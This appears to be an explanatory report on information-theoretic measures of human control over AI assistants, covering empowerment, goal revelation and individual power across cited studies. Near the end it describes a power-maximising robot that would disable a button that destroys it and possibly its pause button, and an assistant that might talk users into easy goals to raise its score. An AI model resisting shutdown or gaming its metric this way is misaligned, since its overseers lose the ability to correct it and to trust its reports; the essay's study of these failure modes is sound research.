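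People need few words for this kind of exchange. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), pairs of players solved puzzles in which each held information that the other lacked. Human pairs succeeded 86% to 91% of the time with about 60 words per dialogue in total, fewer than language models used. People also need fewer words as they get used to each other. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which one player at first described a figure as someone on ice skates with both arms stretched forward, but after a few rounds needed only "the ice skater". A user who corrects an assistant's drafts can develop a similar shorthand if the assistant remembers the corrections.

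### Counting a person's time

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a way to do the accounts for each task. Leverage is the human work that an agent saves, divided by the time its user spends on it:

leverage = hours of work saved / (hours planning + hours answering questions + hours reviewing)

If an agent saves 8 hours of work, and the user spends 10 minutes on instructions, 10 on questions and 20 on checking the result, the leverage is 8 hours divided by 40 minutes, or 12. Loosmore argues that every task requires a certain amount of information from the user. A user who leaves something out of the instructions will have to provide it later, in answer to a question or as a correction.

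Loosmore expects questions and reviews, but not planning, to shrink towards zero as the agent remembers more about its user. Each task still involves some new information, which the user can supply no faster than they can speak. Loosmore estimates that speed at about 20 bits per second. If an eight-hour task contains 2,000 bits of new information, giving the instructions takes at least 100 seconds, so the leverage can't exceed 288. At 13 bits per second, the limit would be about 187. A routine task that runs every week can exceed these limits, because the user gives the instructions only once.

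The framework is a proposal, and Loosmore lists quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how much information in a task is new and how quickly shared memory reduces that amount. The framework also assumes that the agent succeeds. In the example, a user who skips the 20-minute review doubles the leverage from 12 to 24, but might not notice if the agent has done the wrong job.

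## How much can the user's actions change?

In Loosmore's example, the user spends 20 minutes reviewing the agent's work. If the work is nearly always fine, the user nearly always approves it, and such a predictable approval carries almost no information. But the review still lets the user send the work back. A measure that includes this power has to count what a person's actions could change, as well as what the person usually does.

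In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure for animals and robots. They noted that players of the board game Othello tend to do better when they have more moves available, and that money also gives people more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough, though, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore treated the world as a noisy channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it senses afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

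empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ), taken over all ways of choosing the actions

Here A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is what the agent senses at the end of it. Later researchers often define Sₙ as the state of the world instead.

### Cells, walls and boxes

Suppose a robot on a square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west. In the open, each move leads to a different cell, so its empowerment for one move is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner with walls to the north and east, moving in either of those directions leaves the robot where it is. The four moves then have three outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With a single wall, empowerment would still be 2 bits, because staying put would count as a fourth outcome.

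A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also lets the robot stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. A box that the robot can't move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. A box that it can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can influence where the box ends up as well as where it stands. If the robot can't sense the box, however, the figure stays at 5.93. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), the same researchers describe empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism".

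Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. If each of eight buttons lights its own lamp, a user who wants lamp 1 nine times in ten still has 3 bits of empowerment, although each press conveys only 0.75 bits on average.

### When the user can see what is happening

The formula above assumes that the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results. People usually watch and adjust. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and a faulty timer has left the lamp on or off at random. Someone who decides whether to press before looking has no influence over whether the lamp ends up on, but if they look first, they can choose either outcome, which gives them 1 bit of control.

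Ignoring feedback can even reverse which of two situations has higher empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid in which an agent that moves blind risks being reset. The risk grows with the number of blind moves, so the original formula gives the highest empowerment in a narrow corridor. When the agent can react to what it sees, empowerment is higher in the open centre of the grid.

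Allowing feedback creates another problem if we still use ordinary mutual information, which doesn't distinguish influencing something from responding to it. Suppose a light flashes red or green at random ten times, and after each flash someone presses the button of the same colour. The mutual information between the presses and the flashes is 10 bits, even though the presses had no effect on the flashes.

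Directed information, which the engineer James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only influence that runs forward in time:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Oᵢ is what the person observes after action Aᵢ. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about Oᵢ beyond what earlier observations revealed. With the flashing light, the presses only repeat earlier flashes, so every term is zero. With the lamp, the press alone reveals nothing about the lamp's new state, but the press and the earlier state together determine it, so the total is 1 bit.

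*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a law that connects the two measures. The mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. In the flashing-light example, all 10 bits run from the light to the person. The two measures agree when there is no feedback from observations to actions.

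Philippe Capdepuy redefined empowerment using directed information in 2011, according to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026). *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a way to calculate this version recursively. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply it to a person working with a robot, treating the robot as part of the person's environment and averaging over what it might do. A change in the robot's behaviour can therefore raise or lower the person's empowerment even if the person's skills and controls stay the same.

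### One number for noise and lag

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, introduced empowerment to human–computer interaction. Their first example is a window with an OK and a Cancel button. If both buttons work, the user has 1 bit of empowerment. If Cancel has the same effect as OK one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.76 bits. If each button produces either result half the time, the user has zero empowerment despite having two buttons.

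They then built a phone game in which players steer a car along a road that moves unpredictably from side to side. At each step, about 33 times a second, the player can move the car 5 pixels left, 5 pixels right or not at all. With perfect controls, that is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per step. Random noise in the car's position makes the results of the three commands overlap. With a delay, the player no longer knows exactly where the car is, so the researchers replace its position with a probability distribution based on the last position shown and the commands since then. They use this distribution to calculate how much the next command can change.

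| Condition | Noise per step (standard deviation) | Delay | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | None | 1.58 bits |
| Medium | 5 pixels | None | 0.49 bits |
| Low | 5 pixels | 10 steps, about 0.3 seconds | 0.06 bits |

The delay reduces the player's control so much because noise builds up while the player waits. Over eleven steps, the noise's standard deviation grows to √11 × 5, or about 17 pixels, which makes the effect of a 5-pixel move hard to detect. A constant delay without noise would not reduce control in this model, since the player could in principle work out the car's position from past commands. Real players find lag hard to handle, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit on what they could do than as a forecast.

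Twelve people played each version for two minutes. They made the fewest errors and spent the least time off the road in the high-empowerment version, and nine of them liked it best. On average, time off the road, frustration and perceived uncertainty all rose as empowerment fell. Empowerment was about eight times higher in the medium version than in the low one, but performance did not differ significantly between them. With only three versions, the study supports the order of the empowerment scores but not their sizes, and any score that falls as noise and delay increase would have given the same order.

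As control got worse, four of the players moved their fingers nearly 20% less, while three moved them at least 20% more. Empowerment is the same for all the players because it describes the controls, not the player.

Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*, later applied empowerment to reaching movements. Faster and more forceful movements are noisier, so a moving arm has less empowerment than one at rest. In their simulations, average empowerment ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 bits across four ways of moving 16 centimetres in a fifth of a second. They suggest that people may choose movements that keep empowerment high, but they assumed the noise levels and did not test this on people.

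### Learning an interface from its user's commands

The steering game had fixed controls. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan instead let software search for good controls without knowing what the user is trying to do. For a command x that changes the world from state s to state s′, the software tries to maximise

I(x; s′ | s) + I(s; x) = I(x; (s, s′))

The first term measures how much commands influence what happens next. On its own, it would give a keyboard with scrambled letters the same score as a normal one, because every key still types a different letter. The second term measures how closely the user's commands depend on the situation. People press keys more erratically when they don't know where the letters are, so a confusing layout should lower this term. Adding it makes sense for judging an interface, but the total then no longer measures influence alone. For example,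 the person who copied the flashing light would score 1 bit per flash.

The researchers estimate the score by training a neural network to tell real combinations of command and state change from shuffled ones. They first checked the estimates against 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier experiments, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander, a game where the goal is to land a spacecraft between two flags. The average rank correlation between the score and task success was 0.43.

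In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the correlation was at first strongly negative. A copilot had kept the craft from crashing by ignoring many of the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence over the next instant but increased it over the rest of the flight, since a player has no influence after a crash. When the researchers instead measured the effect of commands on the end of the flight, the correlation became positive. They made this change after seeing the negative result, so it explains that result well, but the positive correlation is weak evidence. Using the measure also requires deciding in advance how far ahead the user wants influence.

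Next, 12 people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a random angle. After every ten attempts, the software estimated the score and tried a new angle. In under 30 minutes, it found angles that let people reach targets much more directly than random ones did. The score tracked their performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. For most users, the software settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moves the cursor the opposite way from the mouse. People can learn to reverse their movements consistently, and the score increases with consistency regardless of which direction is correct.

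The Lunar Lander test was harder but had only one player, Reddy, who used hand gestures in front of a webcam. The software had to set eight numbers that turned the distances between his thumb and fingertips into thrust. After 200 attempts he could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed. No gesture fired the left thruster without the main engine, so the interface had removed an option, and he compensated by alternating the remaining thrusters.

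### Assistants that leave the goal to the user

A copilot need not guess the user's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase the user's empowerment instead. They added a bonus to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the user's empowerment

The number c sets the weight given to empowerment. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks surrounded a person, and a robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. A robot that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded when one of its two candidate goals was right. When the true goal wasn't on its list, it succeeded 55% of the time. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further clues. A robot that maximised empowerment instead succeeded every time, though the person needed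 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring robot chose correctly between two candidates.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander with two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so they simulated ten random flights from each position and used the spread of the end points as a substitute. Players landed 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second. The first copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players were also more likely to rate their control as sufficient with it, averaging 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

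Having more influence does not always serve a person's goals. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which keeps many positions within reach, even though the player wanted to land.

### Influence available and influence used

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, replaces the maximum in the definition with a measure based on what people actually do. This "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between a person's current action and later states, given how the person and the assistant behave. It is summed over time, with less weight on the distant future. Software can estimate it from ordinary records of behaviour, whereas the maximum also depends on actions the person has never tried.

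For the panel user with a favourite lamp, effective empowerment is 0.75 bits per press, while available empowerment is 3 bits. The difference matters most for controls that people seldom need. Suppose one of the eight buttons is an emergency stop that nobody has ever pressed. If it broke, available empowerment would fall from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, but effective empowerment wouldn't change. An assistant trained only on effective empowerment would therefore have no incentive to keep the stop button working, and one trained on available empowerment would have only a small incentive.

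Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the human's part. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new assistant, 39 with one that inferred the human's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, so beating the two older methods there shows little. The researchers also prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do on average, provided that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Few real people have such goals. The researchers give the example of a couple who have a child and lose many holiday options, and warn that an assistant shouldn't try to prevent this.

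### Knowing when to stop writing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often begin well but then go on to write a function the programmer didn't want. The researchers instead have the assistant write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

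They find these points with surprisal. Starting from a random place in a finished program, a language model calculates the probability of each token that the programmer wrote next, and the software adds up the surprisals until the next one would push the total past a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The surprisals of the first three add up to 0.24 bits, and the fourth brings the total to 1.98. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the stretch ends after the third token. The researchers then train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. The language model is given only the code so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve, so choices specific to the problem tend to have high surprisal.

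A token can't convey more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy, so a predictable token has little effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token may also have little effective empowerment. For example, a variable's name may be very surprising and make no difference to what the program does. The rule can also miss an important choice that most programmers make the same way. If 95% of them would round a price down, the assistant may round it down for the other 5% too.

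In simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers compared their method, Empower, with untrained assistants, some with a limit on suggestion length, and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. These are the shares of problems solved:

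| Assistant model | Empower, Gemma as programmer | Best baseline | Empower, Llama 70B as programmer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, though one lead is so small that it could be due to chance. Some baselines also wrote short suggestions, so brevity alone doesn't explain the results. But no baseline had the simulated programmer working alone, so the table ranks the assistants without showing how much any of them helped.

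Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. They spent 15 minutes with each on a programming problem.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
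| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. A majority (61%) also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Shorter suggestions leave less to delete, and fewer suggestions mean fewer interruptions, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at the right places. It also didn't measure whether people's own decisions had more effect on the finished program.

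This study used a threshold of 4 bits, which people in a pilot had preferred, instead of the 0.32 bits used in the simulations. The training stretches have a total probability of at least 80% at 0.32 bits, but it can be as low as 6.25% at 4 bits. People apparently wanted suggestions that went well beyond what was nearly certain, perhaps because they could reject a bad one with a single key.

### What an estimate needs to know

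To calculate empowerment exactly, researchers need the probability of every outcome of every sequence of actions. For a car that moves 5 pixels at a time, they can write this down. Trendafilov stresses that accurate models are costly to build and that the measure is only as reliable as the model. Each of the shortcuts avoids some of this work but needs something else:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
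| Spread of simulated end points (Du and colleagues) | A simulator, and similar noise in every situation |
| Score for learned interfaces (*First Contact*) | Records of commands and states, and the right time span |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Sight of the person's actions, and practice by trial and error |
| Surprisal threshold (Ellis and colleagues) | Examples of what people write, and a model that predicts them |

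The simulator method can count randomness as influence. In a gusty part of the sky, the end points would spread out further, so the copilot would earn a larger bonus even though the player had less control.

With any of these methods, someone must also decide which outcomes count as different. On a grid, each cell is a separate outcome. With an assistant that writes letters, two drafts that differ only by a comma are different states, just as an acceptance and a refusal are. If the user can influence thousands of small variations in wording, the measured control may be large even if the assistant always accepts the job offer.

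If nobody has ever told an assistant to stop halfway through a task, records of past use contain no evidence of whether it would. Someone has to give the command to find out, and repeat the test after each update to the assistant.

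## Do high bit counts show that people get what they want?

Telling an assistant to stop tests whether its user can attain one particular goal. Empowerment doesn't include goals, so it also counts futures that the person would never want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add goals and prove how people's success relates to the bits their actions convey and the bits those actions could convey. Succeeding above a certain rate requires a minimum number of bits to get through, but no number of bits guarantees success.

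### Counting the goals within reach

A goal can be any condition on the course of events, such as "the kitchen light is on" or "never enter the room". Goal attainment is the probability that a person reaches a given goal when pursuing it. On a panel with eight buttons for eight lamps, where the machine recognises 90% of presses, goal attainment is 0.9 for each lamp. On any one occasion, seven of these eight figures are hypothetical, because the person wants only one lamp. To calculate them, researchers need a model of what the person would do if they wanted a different lamp.

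Individual power combines the figures for all the goals on a list:

individual power = log₂ Σ (goal attainment)^ζ

If ζ is 1, the sum is the effective number of goals a person can reach. For the panel it is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, so individual power is log₂ 7.2, or 2.85 bits. A larger ζ gives less weight to goals a person reaches unreliably. Suppose Ann can reach two goals with certainty, while Ben can reach any of four goals half the time. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, Ann still has 1 bit, but Ben's sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so he has 0 bits.

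Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows, or how much an observer would learn about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. It is 3 bits if each button reliably lights its own lamp and people want all eight lamps equally often, and zero if every button lights lamp 1.

### Why success guarantees bits

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put these quantities in order:

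floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

To see where the floor comes from, suppose an observer sees which lamp came on and guesses that the person wanted it. The guess is right whenever the person succeeded, so if people usually get what they want, the observer can usually tell what they wanted. This requires that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. Otherwise, the observer wouldn't know which goal to guess.

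Fano's inequality converts the success rate of the guesses into bits. Cao used it to show that too few bits force an AI system to make mistakes, while here it shows that few mistakes require many bits. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it arguably the most versatile tool of its kind. If there are N possible goals and the guess is wrong with probability e, then

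remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term covers wrong guesses, when any of the remaining N − 1 goals might be the true one. For the panel, e is 0.1, so at most 0.47 + 0.28 = 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain. If all eight goals are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so goal revelation is at least 2.25 bits.

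The information transfer rate formula also gives 2.25 bits here, because the two formulas are the same. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, and Fano's inequality shows that this spread conveys the least information for a given accuracy. So if users want all options equally often and accuracy is above chance, the standard score is the least information they could have conveyed at that accuracy.

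Individual power itself can't serve as the floor, because for this panel it is 2.85 bits with ζ = 1, which is more than the panel's capacity of 2.25 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula for individual power and proves that individual power is never below empowerment when ζ is 1 and a perfectly rational person makes a single choice. But for a given list of goals, the floor rises whenever individual power does, so making goals easier to attain raises the number of bits that must get through.

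Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a person's goal can affect events only through their actions. The ordinary data-processing inequality doesn't cover this case, since people also react to what they see. Suppose someone hopes for heads or tails, watches a coin land, and presses "yes" if they got their wish and "no" otherwise. The coin alone reveals nothing about the wish, but the coin and the button press together reveal it. Massey's theorem for channels with feedback handles such cases by counting only influence that runs forward in time.

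Directed information can be higher than goal revelation when people act partly at random. If someone takes a random route to the kitchen, their steps affect what happens, but some of the bits of directed information reveal only the route. The two quantities are equal for someone whose goal and situation fully determine their actions.

Empowerment is by definition at least as large as directed information, because it is the maximum directed information over every possible way of behaving, including the person's actual behavior. Reaching that maximum generally means choosing actions at random, which is a poor way to pursue a goal.

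Events can also reveal little about people's goals because people who want different things may act alike. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, goal revelation is at most 1 bit. A user might type "reply to this job offer" whether they want to accept or refuse, so the assistant cannot tell from the request which they want.

### Nine bits of useless influence

A high bit count doesn't show that people get what they want. To prove this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hallway who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three moves. There is also a board with seven switches, which have nothing to do with the person's goals. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

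If the robot enables the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing on each of the three moves. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot enables the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms on the first, second or third move, or stay in the hallway, which gives only 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goal attainment |
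|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors only | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would lock all the doors. Adding switches to the board makes this error worse, because with 63 switches the board would score 18 bits, while the doors would still score 3.70 bits.

The person could signal with the switches, for example by flipping switch 3 if they want room 3. Signals like this would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, but the person would still be in the hallway. Effective empowerment, the version that Myers and colleagues base on what people actually do, would avoid this mistake. Someone who only tries the doors has no effect while they are locked, so the score would be zero. But if the person started flipping switches out of boredom, the score would rise again.

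### The right signal, the wrong outcome

Goal revelation ignores the switches, but it can miss a different problem. Suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, equally often. The interface delivers the one they want 90% of the time. The rest of the time it fails, and the failure looks the same whichever outcome they wanted. An observer can identify the goal from every success but learns nothing from the failures, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

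Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that 90% of the time a person who wants tea gets coffee and a person who wants coffee gets tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten. Goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but success falls from 90% to zero.

The swap does lower the floor, from 0.53 bits for the working interface to zero. The 0.53 bits is less than the true 0.9 bits because the floor uses only the success rate and allows for the possibility that some failures look like the other goal. In general, a measure that stays the same when someone relabels the goals cannot guarantee any success at all.

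The proof assumes that people keep acting as they did before the swap. With two buttons, they would probably notice after one wrong drink and start pressing the other button, so they would again get the drinks they want. People could adapt in the same way to the reversed mouse that *First Contact* sometimes produced. An assistant that misreads different requests in different ways would be much harder to adapt to, because there would be no simple reversal to learn.

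### Fifty thousand random situations

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both of these cases to make the measures disagree, so they also simulated 50,000 randomly generated situations, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In each situation, a person chooses among eight actions with five possible outcomes, any of which could be their goal. The computer randomly draws the probability that each action leads to each outcome. The person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

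The order of the chain held in every situation. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Full control over five equally likely goals would be 2.32 bits, so these people had little control. Most of the shortfall came from noise, because different actions often led to the same outcome. In a third of the situations, two goals shared a best action, but this accounted for only 0.14 bits of the shortfall on average.

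The highest-scoring of the 50 situations in an environment often differed between measures. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 situations would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. In 88% of environments, the situation with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation.

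The floor is the most useful of these measures for judging success because, in this simulation, it ranks situations by the person's average success rate across the five goals. The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, so if we picked two situations at random from the same environment, the one with higher empowerment would have the lower success rate about one time in five.

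The simulation's setup favours agreement between empowerment and goal revelation. Every outcome is a goal, so the simulated person never controls something useless, and wanting an outcome never causes a different one to be delivered. The person also knows all the probabilities and never makes a mistake. Even so, the rank correlation between the two measures fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. It was 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes but 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes, and most real situations have far more of both.

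Recordings of real users are more encouraging. In all five tasks that *First Contact* examined, the interface with the highest information score was also the one people used most successfully. But each task compared only a few interfaces. Engineers had designed the adaptive ones to help with that task, and none of the interfaces gave users control over something useless.

### Estimating the floor from records

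The floor based on Fano's inequality requires the probability of success for every goal a person might have had. The operator of a real assistant has only a record of what people did want and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor that uses two averages from such a record. P is the share of interactions that satisfied the user's goal. K is the average number of goals on the list that each interaction satisfied, intended or not. If there are N goals on the list, a goal picked at random would have been satisfied with probability q = K/N, and

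goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

This measures how far the success rate differs from chance. Suppose there are eight goals, users succeed 90% of the time, and each interaction satisfies one goal on average. Then q is 1/8, and the formula gives 0.9 log₂ 7.2 + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.875) = 2.56 − 0.31, or 2.25 of a possible 3 bits. Unlike the floor from Fano's inequality, this one also works when a single course of events can satisfy several goals:

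| Success rate | Goals satisfied per interaction, out of 8 | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.25 bits |
| 90% | 4 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 0.19 bits |

An assistant that satisfies 7.2 of the eight goals every time may be excellent. Its users are usually happy, but their success is no evidence that it responds to what they want. In the last row, the assistant always satisfies a goal other than the user's. The floor is above zero because reliably avoiding the user's goal also requires information about it. An operator should therefore report the success rate alongside the bits.

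The formula assumes that users hold every goal on the list equally often, which is rarely true in real records. For the copilot that always selects the more popular of two targets, N is 2 and K is 1, and the formula gives the same misleading 0.53 bits as the information transfer rate. It again gives only 0.39 bits for the decoder alone.

One simple remedy is to define q as the success rate that would result from shuffling the recorded goals among the interactions. The proof still works with this definition. Shuffling leaves the copilot's success rate at 90%, so its floor is zero. For the decoder alone, shuffling lowers the success rate from 85% to 72%, which gives a floor of about 0.06 bits. This is well below the true figure of 0.15 bits, but the two floors rank the systems correctly.

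To use either version, the operator must know each user's goal, have a complete enough list of goals, and be able to tell whether each interaction satisfied the user. A request is already an action, so if the operator takes the goal from the request, a writer who wanted "bitter" but settled for the suggested "better" counts as a success.

Goals also change during an interaction, but the theory assumes that each interaction has one fixed goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' paper began as a long exchange in which one of them developed the research questions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The researcher decided which results to keep, refine or set aside as they appeared, so nobody could have written down a goal at the start to check the finished paper against.

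Success labels can be unreliable even when the goal is clear. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) examined conversations in which 13 language models tried to achieve assigned goals. Of 2,806 results rated high for goal achievement, 1,010 (36%) failed a check of whether the outcome was valid. If the same share of successes in the eight-goal example were false, the success rate would fall from 90% to 58%. The floor would drop from 2.25 to about 0.83 bits, assuming each interaction still satisfied one goal on average.

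Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring assistants but not for training them, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. An assistant might, for instance, learn to talk its users into goals it can easily meet.

### Machines that put goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham propose a training objective based on individual power. They derive its formula from axioms, conditions they think any measure of power should meet. Renaming the goals should not change a person's power. Making any goal easier to attain should increase it, and adding an impossible goal should leave it unchanged. These axioms, together with one that goals contribute independently, lead to a sum with one term for each goal.

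Three more axioms determine the rest of the formula. The first is a preference for reliable success, under which shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The second is that delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power, which leaves only terms of the form (goal attainment)^ζ, with ζ above 1. The third is that power over two unrelated matters must add up, which requires the logarithm.

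The axioms don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With that value, someone facing eight lamps that light at random has −3 bits of individual power, compared with 3 bits for someone with full control.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) ran a small test of an earlier version of the proposal, simulating a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open cell of the grid as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

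The newer paper finds that in other simple situations, such a robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. For example, if people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the best policy under one set of assumptions is to ask once. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, since empowerment doesn't account for people's mistakes.

For the same reason, a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while Heitzig and Potham's would stop adding them when the list became too confusing, though it might stop late. Suppose a person picks the right option from a menu of five 83% of the time. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the best menu at about 19 options, from which the same person would pick the right one only 53% of the time. Individual power rises from 1.8 to 2.4 bits because the extra options outweigh the extra mistakes.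 So even a measure built on goal attainment can rise while people get what they want less often.

The robot also has reasons to protect itself. Under most conditions Heitzig and Potham examined, it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

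Their full objective covers everyone the robot affects and gives the most weight to those with the least power. This addresses a problem shown in an experiment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, where maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of simulated environments.

### Who writes the list of goals?

A measure based on goals needs a list of them, and the result can depend on which goals are listed. Suppose a user wants to decide whether to accept or refuse a job offer. One assistant always accepts but lets the user choose among 16 fonts, while a second uses a single font but lets the user accept or refuse. If the goals are "accept" and "refuse", the first assistant gives the user 0 bits of individual power and the second gives 1 bit. If the list instead counts "accept" in each of the 16 fonts as a separate goal, even though the user doesn't care about the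 font, the first assistant scores 4 bits and the second still scores 1.

Heitzig and Potham recognise the danger that a list may divide some goals into many more variations than others, by accident or because someone wants a better score. One fix they consider is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But each setting of the switchboard would then be a goal, and the robot that locked the doors could again score higher than the one that opened them. Someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

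They also suggest that software could weight goals by how likely people are to have them and adjust the weights as it learns about a user. This would give the fonts little weight if few people cared about them, but it would also give little weight to any other rare goal. For the user who wants lamp 1 nine times in ten, a panel on which every button lights lamp 1 would score nearly as well as a working one.

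## What does meaningful human control require that bits do not record?

Stopping an assistant halfway through a task is one of those rare goals. Suppose a user presses the stop button in one session out of 1,000. The entropy of pressing or not pressing is

0.001 × log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits per session

A choice between two equally popular fonts carries 1 bit per session, about 88 times as much as a stop button pressed in one session out of 1,000. But if each press prevents a loss of $100,000, the button saves the user $100 per session on average. If the right font is worth $1 more than the wrong one, and the assistant would otherwise guess, the font menu is worth 50 cents per session. The stop button is therefore worth 200 times as much.

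If someone disconnected the stop button, a user who types 60 bits of instructions per session would lose only about 0.02% of the information they convey. Measured by empowerment, a working stop button is worth a full bit, but so is the font menu. Heitzig and Potham's individual power measure doesn't distinguish them either, because it treats all goals alike. With 100 fully attainable goals, losing "stop the assistant" lowers individual power by log₂(100/99), or 0.014 bits, the same as losing a font.

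Waiting for users to press the button is also a slow way to test it. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 presses in a row without a failure. Users would take about 300,000 sessions to press it that many times.

Regulators consider the stakes directly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore's governance framework asks organisations to set checkpoints for human approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual system behaviour, and user-set limits. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or override the output of high-risk systems.

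### Tracking and tracing

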